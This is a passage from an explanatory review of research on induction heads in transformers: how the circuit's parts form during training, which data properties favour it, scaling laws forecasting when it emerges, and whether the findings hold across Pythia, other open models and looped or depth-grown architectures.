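3. Once $\alpha$ has grown, sharper previous-token attention pays off too.

The exponentials make the last stage especially steep. If $\alpha$ is 6, raising $\beta_1$ from 0 to 5 increases $y$ from 0.67 to 5.7 and $z$ from about 5% to 95% of $\xi$. Reddy calls such steep regions "cliffs" in the loss landscape.

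Reddy chose these three numbers, whereas Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent set in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They studied a similar labeling task in a two-layer transformer, modified so that each layer writes its output into a separate space. They proved that 19 numbers describe all of the network's weights throughout training, however large the network is, under three idealized conditions: every weight starts at zero, each training step uses the entire data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction.

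Only three of the 19 grew large in ordinary training, and they had the same roles as Reddy's three. When the researchers trained those three alone, the loss fell in almost the same way, but slightly earlier.

Muşat and colleagues also proved that the output weight emerges first, then matching, then previous-token attention. With $N$ labeled items, the output weight takes time proportional to $N$ to emerge, because untrained attention averages over the whole input and the correct label is only a small part of that average. Matching takes time proportional to $N^2$, because two untrained layers each dilute its training signal. By then the first layer receives a strong training signal, so previous-token attention follows quickly. These results require further assumptions, including that training changes only the three numbers and that the question is always about the last item. They do not establish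 whether longer contexts delay induction heads in real language models.

The three numbers closely match the subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. This agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, but all three studies used similarly structured labeling tasks. The parts could form in a different order on other data.

### Does an easier solution help or delay the circuit?

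Before the jump, the models in both Reddy's and Singh's experiments learned a cruder strategy of guessing among the labels in the input. Reddy tested whether this mattered by using only eight labels and showing all of them in every input, so that guessing among them gave no advantage. Only two of six runs learned the task properly, and the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. His equations explain this result, because $\xi$ gets no initial push when there are no absent labels to rule out. He concluded that the easy strategy acts as a curriculum that prepares the network for the harder one.

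Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found the opposite on another task. They generated each sequence from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. Every sequence had its own randomly chosen probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the input. A two-layer attention-only transformer went through three stages, which an invented sequence, A A B A A B A A B, can illustrate:

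| Strategy | Estimate that A comes next |
|---|---|
| Treat all tokens as equally likely | 1/2 |
| Count single tokens in the input | 6/9, or 67% |
| Count what followed the current token, B | 2/2, or 75% after adding one to each count |

Adding one gives the best estimate when all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The last strategy is a statistical form of induction because it uses every earlier occurrence of the current token instead of copying from one of them. The model's loss stayed near that of the single-token strategy for a long time, then fell rapidly. One-layer models never showed this final drop.

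When Edelman and colleagues trained models on sequences in which single-token counts were uninformative, the models learned much faster and had no long plateau. They did better even on the original kind of sequence. Single-token counting, the easier solution, therefore seemed to delay the circuit. In a simplified model, the researchers found that training initially pushes the first layer mostly toward attending to the current token, which suits single-token counting. It pushes the layer strongly toward the previous token only after the second layer has begun to match.

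These findings are compatible if the effect of the easier strategy depends on which part of the circuit it trains. Guessing among the labels in Reddy's task trains the classifier, which the induction head later needs. Counting single tokens pulls the first layer toward the wrong position.

The simplified model also predicts that, as the first layer learns to attend to the previous token, it should start to favor tokens at every odd distance back, although only a distance of one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the loss fell. This is good evidence for their account, because there is no other obvious reason to expect the pattern.

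The jump does not seem to require a competing strategy of this kind. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) replaced tokens with random vectors. The last vector was correlated with one earlier vector, and the model had to output the vector that followed that earlier one. The model had no associations to memorize and no frequencies to count. The loss still stayed flat and then dropped sharply, and the scores for previous-token heads and induction heads rose at the same time. This happened in models with 2 to 32 layers, although the training settings affected when the drop came and how sharp it was.

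Early checkpoints of language models rely on overall token frequencies in the training data, according to Barez and colleagues. This differs from Edelman's single-token stage, which uses the current input. A closer parallel to Edelman's stage might be the crude copying heads of one-layer models, which promote earlier tokens that plausibly come next. It is unclear whether such heads help or delay induction in larger models.

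### Data that make the circuit worth learning

An induction circuit will not form if a model can reduce its loss more easily in another way. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images and another image to label. A character's label stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorize it. In "bursty" inputs, the character to be labeled also appeared three times among the labeled images, so the model could look up the label there instead.

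To see which strategy a model had learned, the researchers tested it on new characters with random labels, where only looking up could work. They also tested it on familiar characters that were missing from the labeled images, where only memory could work. Several features of the data favored looking up:

- **Burstiness:** more inputs contained the character in question several times.
- **Many rare classes:** looking up improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer.
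- **Changing labels:** a character could have different labels in different inputs, though only one within any input.
- **Variation within a class:** the same character appeared in different people's handwriting, which made it harder to memorize.

Most of these changes made memory worse, so the two strategies seemed to compete. Models used both well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequency roughly inversely proportional to rank. Word frequencies in natural languages follow a similar pattern. Natural text is also bursty, since an unusual name may be absent from most documents but appear many times in one.

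Chan and colleagues measured few-shot accuracy and did not look for induction heads. Reddy reproduced most of their findings in his two-layer network and in the version whose attention layers had only two trainable numbers, which connects the findings to the induction circuit. He suggests that the model learns to memorize and to look up at the same time but at different speeds, and that whichever strategy first brings the loss close to zero removes the pressure to learn the other. More classes slow memorization, and more repetition makes the model learn lookup faster.

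Architecture also matters. When Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks of the same size on the same data, the networks never looked up labels better than chance.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* masked the training loss to discourage copying in language models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. This suppressed induction throughout training, which supports the idea that the circuit forms because copying reduces the loss.

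### What trained circuits compute

The circuits that form on statistical tasks do more than find an exact match and copy its successor. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, studied sequences in which the next token depended on the last two. Exact repeats of a longer pattern are rare, so a model that counted only those would often have little to go on. The researchers showed that an induction circuit can also use partial matches. In its simplest form, it gives token $m$ the probability

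$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s = m} e^{\beta n_s}}{\sum_{s} e^{\beta n_s}}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at an earlier position $s$, and $n_s$ is how many of the tokens before it match the model's current context, position by position. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the circuit prefers fuller matches.

Suppose the current context is "red fox". Earlier, "ran" followed "red fox", "slept" followed "gray fox" and "pecked" followed "red hen", and 20 other positions match neither word. With $\beta = 2$, "ran" gets 61% of the probability, and "slept" and "pecked" get 8% each. With $\beta = 5$, "ran" gets almost 99%, which is close to strict copying. If "red fox" had never appeared before, the partial matches would get more of the probability. Older language models based on word counts used similar methods, known as smoothing and backoff.

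A special token at the start of the sequence adds another form of smoothing. It always receives a fixed amount of the attention score, which has the same effect as adding a small constant to every count, as in the 75% estimate above. Elhage and colleagues had seen induction heads attend to such a token when there was no match, and this behavior may be useful for smoothing.

D'Angelo and colleagues found the predicted attention patterns in trained two-layer transformers, including a standard one with MLPs. When the data made the most recent token more informative, the models gave that token more weight. The models were small and had a vocabulary of five tokens.

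The prefix-matching score would not reveal this behavior. In a repeated random sequence, the correct position matches the whole recent context and other positions match almost nothing, so a head that also uses partial matches would still score highly. Partial matching also differs from the fuzzy induction of the 2022 thesis, which matches tokens by meaning rather than identity.

Whether a circuit stays soft depends on the task. Gonon and colleagues proved that, in a simplified attention model whose loss approaches zero, the weights can keep growing slowly, making the choice of match ever sharper. Their proof needs several technical conditions, and their task has only one correct match. D'Angelo and colleagues compared two kinds of data. When contexts that ended in the same token had related probabilities, partial matches were informative, and the trained circuits spread their attention over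 them. When the contexts' probabilities were unrelated, a circuit with a start token could predict almost as well as possible while attending only to exact matches.

### Testing the explanation in language models

The evidence on interacting parts and their order comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested a related question in language-model pretraining, using four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They estimated how much each training text helped induction heads form, then retrained the models, either ignoring the most influential texts (at most 10% of the total) or repeating them.

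Ignoring the influential texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had little effect. Many of the most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or meaningless strings. The models eventually reached similar prefix-matching scores either way, so these texts mainly affected how quickly the heads formed.

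Chen and colleagues found influential texts spread evenly over the period they examined, not clustered around the jump as would be expected if an unusual batch of data had caused it. Influential texts from well before or well after the jump also worked when the researchers moved them into it. Prefix-matching scores still rose when the model trained on only a random 5% of the texts during that window. These results agree with the toy models, in which the data push toward induction all along but have little effect at first.

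The result does not show that three subcircuits cause the delay, since other forms of gradual learning could produce a late jump from steady data. Chen and colleagues also found that the use of context improved or worsened with prefix-matching scores. They measured the use of context much like the token-loss difference, but compared the 500th token with the average of the first 50. They regard this finding as causal evidence for the 2022 thesis, though they acknowledge possible confounders. For example, repetitive text might strengthen other heads that use context.

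A more direct test would clamp the subcircuits during language-model pretraining. The smeared-key experiment comes fairly close, because it supplied most of what a previous-token head does, and two-layer models improved earlier, as the theory would predict.

The assumption that the parts are useless alone may also hold less well in natural text. A previous-token head can help a model predict "City" after "New York" without any induction, so it might form early. Reddy notes that many large models use the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, which could put copying partly in place from the start. But when Singh and colleagues supplied either of these parts, the rest of the circuit still formed abruptly, only faster. The jump could therefore still occur in language models even if only two parts depend on each other to be useful.

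The drop in loss is also larger in the toy tasks than it should be in ordinary text. Loss on the toy tasks falls almost to zero because looking up the answer is the whole task. In ordinary text, copying helps predict only some of the tokens, so the same mechanism would produce a small drop.

### The analogy with physics

Researchers use "phase change" and similar terms loosely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) treats "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" as synonyms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) points out that "the induction phase transition" could refer to either of two events. In two models with about 1 billion active parameters, the induction circuit reached its final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens. Heads that direct much of their attention to the start token developed after more than ten times as many tokens.

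In physics, a phase transition usually occurs at a critical value of a quantity such as temperature, and it is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. An induction circuit instead forms over time during training, in a network that is not in equilibrium. Edelman and colleagues cite a warning that apparent jumps in deep learning can be continuous when measured differently. The clamping experiments are a good example because they break a sudden change into parts that the model can learn smoothly.

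The toy product's jump looks sharper when its factors start closer to zero. If each factor starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the product takes about 98 units of time to reach 0.5 instead of 8, but the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 still takes 1.4. On a graph of the whole run, the rise would look almost vertical, but only because the wait before it is longer. No critical point separates one kind of behavior from another. None of these theories of induction heads requires such a point, so "phase change" is best read as describing the curve's shape.

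## Whether the moment of formation can be forecast

Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change at similar points in training in all their models with more than one layer, but those models also had similar training settings. Each had a context of 8,192 tokens and trained on about a million tokens per step at that stage. The results therefore could not show whether the timing depends on these settings or can be forecast from them.

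### A law based on batch size and context length

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025, revised 2026), Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider of Georgetown University varied both context length and batch size. They trained GPT-2-type models with 50 million, 125 million and 350 million parameters on one billion tokens of English web text, and saved 30 checkpoints of each. With the smallest model, which has only two layers, they varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a fixed batch size of 16 sequences per step, then varied the batch size from 4 to 512 at a fixed context of 1,024 tokens.

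To date the formation of induction heads, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three connected straight lines to it, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The emergence point is where the first two lines meet. This is the beginning of the rise, so most of the increase in the score comes later.

With $B$ for batch size and $C$ for context length, the number of training tokens at the emergence point is

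$$N = T \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

With a larger batch size $B$ or context length $C$, induction heads form after more tokens but fewer training steps. The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by $B \times C$, the tokens in each step. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55% but lowers the number of steps by 23%. Doubling the context length raises the tokens by 30% and lowers the steps by 35%.

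The Pythia models have a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. For them the law gives

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens},$$

which is about step 390. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads in these models near step 1,000, but they compared only eight checkpoints and looked for heads that had already formed.

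### How well the law fits

Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law to 35 models, 29 of their own and six from Pythia, and found a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. They did not set any models aside for a final test, and checked the law on unseen data only by five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting it to 28 models and predicting the other seven. The law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the number of steps among the models left out. These figures may be somewhat too high, because all six Pythia models share the same settings, and any that were left out may have had near-duplicates among the models used for fitting.

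They also trained six of the configurations with two more random seeds. The emergence point varied little from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of between about 2% and 16%. Applying the published law to the averages shows where it does well and where it doesn't:

| Batch size | Context length | Observed (million tokens) | Law (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 21 | 16 |
| 16 | 256 | 28 | 27 |
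| 16 | 1,024 | 53 | 46 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 94 | 60 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 127 | 170 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 426 | 407 |

The law's predictions are within about 40% of the observed values in every row, over a twentyfold range. That is useful accuracy for so simple a formula, but the high correlation makes it sound more precise than it is. Runs with more tokens per step use more tokens before almost any change occurs in training. In these six rows, tokens per step correlates with the observed values at 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, about as well as the law does.

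The errors also follow a pattern, because the law does not capture the diminishing returns from longer contexts and larger batches. At a batch size of 16, lengthening the context from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of steps to a third, and going from 256 to 1,024 cut it roughly in half. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 saved only 11%, where the law predicts 35%. The number of steps fell by 70% between batch sizes of 16 and 128, but only by another 16% between 128 and 512. A law with constant exponents averages over this flattening, so it is likely to be inaccurate beyond the largest settings in the fit.

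Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads formed, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, although other work finds that previous-token attention begins earlier in larger models. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero, but the 95% confidence interval is consistent with the largest model needing anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many steps as the smallest. Above 350 million parameters, the evidence comes entirely from Pythia, which has public checkpoints at steps 256, 512 and 1,000 but none in between. A moderate difference in timing between a 1-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model could easily go undetected between those checkpoints.

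Forming induction heads in fewer steps did not always produce a better model. With one billion training tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, the final loss improved as the batch size rose to 64, then got worse at larger batch sizes, even though the heads kept forming in fewer steps.

### Applying the law to the 2022 models

The models that Olsson's team trained offer a harder test, because Aoyama's team did not include them in the fit. The following calculation comes from neither paper, and a context of 8,192 tokens lies well outside the fitted range. At about one million tokens per step, the batch size is about 128, and the law gives

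$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 21.3 \times 30.7 \approx 0.4 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

Olsson and colleagues observed the phase change in their small models at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, so the law predicts it too early by a factor of at least two and a half.

One difference is the learning-rate warm-up, which lasted 1.5 billion tokens for the 2022 models and about 10 million for Aoyama's. If the increase was linear, the 2022 models had reached only about a quarter of their full learning rate at 0.4 billion tokens, when the law predicts that induction heads start to form. If progress toward the circuit depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, 0.4 billion tokens at the full rate correspond to about 1.1 billion under the slow warm-up, which is where the observed window begins.

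Diminishing returns from longer contexts could explain the gap about as well. At a batch size of 128 and a context of 1,024, Aoyama's models needed about 970 steps. If doubling the context reduces the number of steps by 11% and lengthening it further has no effect, the 2022 models would need about 870 steps, or 0.9 billion tokens. Training the same model with a short and a long warm-up would show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, the law is a forecast only for training runs similar to those it is based on.

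### How repetitive the data must be

Batch size and context length affect *when* induction heads form. To study *whether* they form, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text and controlled two properties of it:

- **Frequency:** the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context.
- **Reliability:** how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

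In the ten-token sequence "lamp seven river cloud stone glass lamp seven stone glass", the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. Of these four, "lamp" and "stone" are followed by the same token as before, "seven" is followed by a different one, and "glass" is followed by nothing, so the reliability is 2/4.

They trained 60 two-layer models with a context of 64 tokens, each on a different combination of the two properties. Strong induction heads formed on one side of a fairly clear boundary:

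$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Along this curve, the best head has a predicted prefix-matching score of 0.5. If 20% of tokens are repeats, for example, reaching that score requires a repeated token to be followed by the same token as before about 29% of the time.

Reliability matters more than frequency. A text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as one with the values reversed, but only the first produced induction heads. A plausible explanation is that in the second text, a head that copies the token that followed the earlier occurrence would be wrong nine times out of ten, so training would do little to strengthen it.

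Near the boundary, formation also depended on other properties of the data. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when both a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and the tokens fell into categories with similar successors.

The boundary does not transfer well to real text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama's team used, about 17% of tokens are repeats, and the same successor follows only 7% of the time, while the boundary requires 30%. Yet models trained on this text with a 64-token context still formed induction heads, though less steeply than models with longer contexts. This may be because the averages hide variation within natural text. Some words, such as names, repeat much more reliably than others, and some documents are far more repetitive than the rest, whereas the artificial text used the same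 rates throughout. Chen and colleagues' finding that highly repetitive texts helped induction heads form the most supports this explanation.

### When the rise is gradual

With shorter contexts, the prefix-matching score rose after more training steps and less steeply. No induction heads formed at context lengths of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Over 95% of natural text sequences that short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so the heads would have almost nothing to copy. The length itself does not prevent induction, since Tom Lieberum reported in his comment on the 2022 paper that models easily learned it on artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

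To separate repetition from context length, Aoyama and colleagues selected stretches of real text to control what share contained a repeated pair. A higher share made the score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. When only 30% of the stretches contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. The timing of the phase change thus seems to depend mainly on the number of tokens in each step, while the amount of repetition affects how abrupt it is.

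The rise can also be gradual in larger models with ordinary contexts. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* tracked models with about 1 billion active parameters. In those trained on DCLM, a web collection, induction developed gradually, while heads that attend to the start token appeared in a sharp jump. The study used only ten widely spaced checkpoints per model, too few to describe either curve in detail. But the same checkpoints showed a jump in the start-token heads, so their spacing alone probably doesn't explain the gradual rise in induction.

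These findings make it risky to define the phase change by its abruptness, because a model could acquire the same circuit gradually, without a visible bump in its loss curve.

### Why longer contexts can also cause delay

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found that longer contexts delay induction heads, apparently the opposite of Aoyama's result. They trained small transformers on lists of random token pairs followed by a query. After "Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A" and then "Z", for instance, the correct answer is "Y". With $V$ possible tokens and $P$ pairs in the list, the number of steps before accuracy reached 5% was approximately

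$$0.55 \times V^{0.79} \times P^{2.25}$$

Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes learning take almost five times as many steps, whereas in Aoyama's law, doubling the context reduces the number of steps by about a third.

A simplified model shows where the delay comes from. It has one attention layer and has to find one relevant token among $L$ and transform it correctly. Let $w$ measure how well it has learned the transformation, and $a$ how strongly its attention favors the relevant token. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

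$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \lambda(1 + a), \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \lambda w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{L\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of components in each token's vector. As in the labeling task of Muşat and colleagues, untrained attention dilutes the signal from the relevant token. A longer input dilutes it further, which makes $\lambda$ smaller and slows the growth of both $w$ and $a$. If the relevant token appears several times, $\lambda$ grows in proportion, and the wait shortens. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed this effect in the pairs task, where repeating the queried token sped up learning by as much as a factor of four. Too much repetition led the models to favor the most frequent answer, which failed on lists without repeats.

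The simplified model needs only one attention pattern, but induction needs two. The researchers suggest that each pattern adds to the exponent on the number of pairs, which would explain why that exponent exceeds 2. This fits well with the quadratic growth that Muşat and colleagues proved for their task.

Aoyama and colleagues think the conflict arises because a longer context both helps and hinders the formation of induction heads. In ordinary language modeling, it adds tokens to every step and repeated pairs to every sequence, which helps the heads form. It also adds distractors and puts more distance between a token and its earlier occurrence, which makes the right position harder to find. The pairs task mostly isolates this difficulty. Zucchet's models saw 32 lists per step and answered one query per list, so a longer list made each query harder without adding more queries. A language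 model instead makes a prediction at every position, so doubling the context doubles the number of predictions it learns from.

This explanation is plausible and has some support. If the benefits level off while the difficulty keeps growing, lengthening the context should help less and eventually delay formation. The number of steps saved does shrink as contexts grow from 64 to 2,048 tokens. In another set of runs, with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, Aoyama's team saw signs that induction heads formed later at the longest contexts. They say they do not know whether this reversal is systematic or whether harder retrieval caused it.

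### Whether this counts as a mechanistic prediction

Researchers can use Aoyama's law before a training run begins, which meets the first standard that Biderman and colleagues set for a science of training. But the law is a poor test of the circuit theory, because none of its terms refers to a previous-token head, matching or copying, and almost any pair of exponents would have been consistent with the theory. Aoyama and colleagues also cite an earlier study, by two of them, in which batch size had a similar effect on when models develop attention patterns that follow grammar. The law may therefore describe how quickly transformers learn many things, including induction heads.

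Chen and colleagues concluded that induction heads form once training reaches a critical number of tokens. In Aoyama's runs, the heads formed after anywhere from 21 million to 426 million tokens, so any such threshold must depend on the training settings.

Muşat and colleagues' result is closer to a mechanistic prediction, because they derived it from the parts of the circuit and then checked it in simulations. Such a result is hard to carry over to real training. In a simpler task with a single attention layer, Zucchet and colleagues found that the waiting time grew with sequence length to the power 1.07 under plain gradient descent and 0.57 under Adam, an optimizer that adapts the size of each weight's updates. A theory that ignores the optimizer will probably get the exponent wrong for a language model. Nobody has yet derived Aoyama's exponents of 0.63 and 0.38 from the circuit.

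The experiments on repetition test the theory more directly. If induction heads form because copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token lowers the loss, their formation should depend on how reliably the same token follows each time. In the experiments, it did. The theory did not predict the exact boundary, but if reliability had made no difference, that would have been strong evidence against it.

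*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) comes closest to a mechanistic forecast made in advance. Its constants were fixed before any of the six test models were measured, and all six predictions came within 25% of the observed value, with a median error of 5%. In a separate check on OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture, training data and tokenizer, the measured value was 1.244, compared with the 1.241 fixed beforehand. A version that needs less compute uses one attention score from step 512, after 0.36% of training, when the models still show no sign of induction. Its median error was 12.8%.

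A control experiment suggests that these forecasts depend on the circuit. Predictions from 200 random heads had an error of 42.5%, no better than guessing, compared with 8.7% for the head that the paper identifies as a causal precursor of induction. The test covered only six models, and because the method needs a score from step 512, it cannot help choose the settings before a run. Still, the forecast works only if one knows which component to watch, unlike Aoyama's law.

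## Whether the finding holds in other architectures and at larger scale

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn the same features (the properties of the input that a network represents) and the same circuits. Researchers can analyze only a few models in detail, so the value of that work depends on whether the results carry over to others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, quotes Chris Olah and colleagues as saying that if the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features and look for the same entries in every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope they stopped changing.

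Induction heads could be universal in four senses. Other models might have heads with the same behavior, build that behavior from the same circuit, develop it at the same point in training, or depend on it as much for in-context learning. A very large model could contain induction heads that pass every test and still do most of its in-context learning through other mechanisms.

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing models:

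| Axis | What two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same thing |
| Developmental | Components that form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | Components in the same layer or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Components that work with other parts of the network in the same way |
| Configurational | Components that occupy the same region of weight space or activation space |

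In Trott's view, only a shared function is strictly necessary for calling two circuits the same, but matches on other axes should increase confidence. He argues that induction heads match on the first four axes. The claim about position is doubtful, since Olsson and colleagues found these heads in the last layer of small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of 24- and 40-layer models. None of the axes covers the heads' role in in-context learning.

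### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Olsson's team trained each of its models only once. Trott examined how much the timing of the previous-token head, the simpler half of the circuit, varies between runs. He used nine training runs, each with a different random seed, of Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For every head, he averaged the attention from each token to the previous one over sentences from ten English stories. He then recorded the highest average of any head at each of 16 checkpoints.

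The score rose around step 1,000, or after about 2 billion tokens, in all 36 models. A single curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for runs of the same model size and 0.95 for different sizes. High correlations are to be expected when every curve stays flat, rises once and levels off. The shared timing is more informative, although Trott had no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000 and only four after that.

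The layer in which the heads formed varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. This is consistent with the circuit theory, because an induction head can use a previous-token head's output from any earlier layer.

Trott found that in larger models, previous-token attention began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of this difference may arise because larger models have more heads, so the highest score among them would tend to be higher even if each head developed in the same way. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not whether they pass on the identity of the preceding token, as the induction circuit requires. Aoyama and colleagues detected no effect of model size on when induction heads themselves form.

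### Circuits across sizes and checkpoints

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues traced whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Induction heads contribute to both tasks. At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much each connection between components affected the answer, then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

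In most of the models, the induction heads in these circuits appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. The heads that copy the correct name in the first task appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

Individual heads were less stable than the circuits they belonged to. Some lost their function as training continued, though the model performed as well as before, and different heads could carry out the same step at different times. The overall algorithm stayed the same and was similar in small and large models, although larger models used more components. A finding about how several heads work together is therefore more likely to hold throughout training than a finding about one specific head.

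The agreement on timing is weaker evidence than it seems. All Pythia models have the same context length and batch size, so Aoyama's law predicts that they will form induction heads at about the same time. Even if the law holds for models with other settings, the figure of 2 billion tokens does not. Much of the other evidence on timing in larger models also comes from Pythia models, so several studies that seem to confirm one another describe the same family.

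Other abilities develop at this stage too. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how well Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's representations of the word in the two sentences and compared it with people's ratings of how related the meanings are. The match improved markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

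A model cannot tell these meanings apart by copying, because neither sentence repeats anything. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads most closely linked to the improvement were sensitive to the helpful word's position. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads also worked on altered sentences, such as ones with "kind of" inserted before the ambiguous word. These results are consistent with the idea that models learn composition in general during the phase change, which is the main rival to the 2022 thesis. Finding the same timing in every model would not rule out that explanation.

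### Transformers from other developers

In his replication, Tom Lieberum gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo a Harry Potter text in which the first paragraph appears twice. Nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first, both in head 20 of layer 21 of the largest GPT-2 and in head 0 of layer 12 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. This confirms the behavior but not the circuit behind it, because GPT-2 can perform induction in two ways that give the same attention pattern.

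*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations of induction heads in later open models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-1.5B. The models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the input. With all induction heads ablated, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads did little harm.

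The study also examines a common case in real text, where a word has several successors in one document. "New", for example, may be followed by "York" in one place and "Orleans" in another, so matching the current token alone is not enough to determine what to copy. The researchers attribute the models' success to induction heads that adapt their attention to the wider context. Like the longer matches that Redwood Research found in two-layer models, this extends the simple circuit to use more context than the current token.

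These effects are large, but the experiment's design favored induction heads. The models had to learn the artificial sequences from the input, so they could not rely on general knowledge. The researchers also zeroed the heads' outputs, which can overstate the heads' importance.

### Models that reuse their layers

A depth-grown transformer starts with a few layers and repeatedly duplicates some of them during training, after which the copies develop separately. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers more than once to each input. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared these two recent designs with a standard 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters. The grown model began with four layers and added four at a time. The looped model had 28 distinct layers and used eight of them twice, so each input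 also passed through 36 layers. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

All three models developed strong induction heads. Kapl and colleagues traced the 12 strongest in the grown model back through the duplications to only four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of these were already good at prefix matching before the model first grew, and ten of the final 12 descend from those two. Strong heads therefore recur every four layers in the grown model, at the same place within the layer. In the looped model, they recur each time the shared block runs.

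The location and number of induction heads therefore depend partly on how researchers build the model. The copies also cannot count as separate cases of a network learning the same solution.

The grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the standard model did. When the researchers ablated larger shares of the heads, both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference fell further in those two models than in the standard one.

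The results at individual positions count more against the 2022 thesis. The researchers ablated 9% of the heads and measured how much the loss rose across a context of 4,096 tokens. The rise from ablating induction heads grew with position, while the rise from ablating function vector heads appeared early and then stayed roughly level. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually mattered more than function vector heads for predicting later tokens. This did not happen in the standard model, even though ablating induction heads there reduced the token-loss difference more.

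An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Heads ablated | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Fall in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Function vector | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Ablating the function vector heads raises the loss more than ablating the induction heads at both positions, but subtracting one position's loss from the other's cancels nearly all of that increase. The token-loss difference picks out heads whose contribution grows between the two positions, and a head that helps equally throughout the text hardly affects it. We cannot tell from the loss alone how much of that steady contribution comes from using the context. Still, in a standard model of this size, the token-loss difference, which Olsson's team chose as its measure, ranks the two kinds of head differently than the loss on later tokens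 does.

For the same reason, a larger token-loss difference does not always mean better predictions. The grown and looped models gained more from context than the standard model, but they predicted early tokens worse. The grown model caught up with the standard model at around token 1,000 and then overtook it, while the looped model, which has fewer distinct weights, stayed behind throughout.

### Induction on speech

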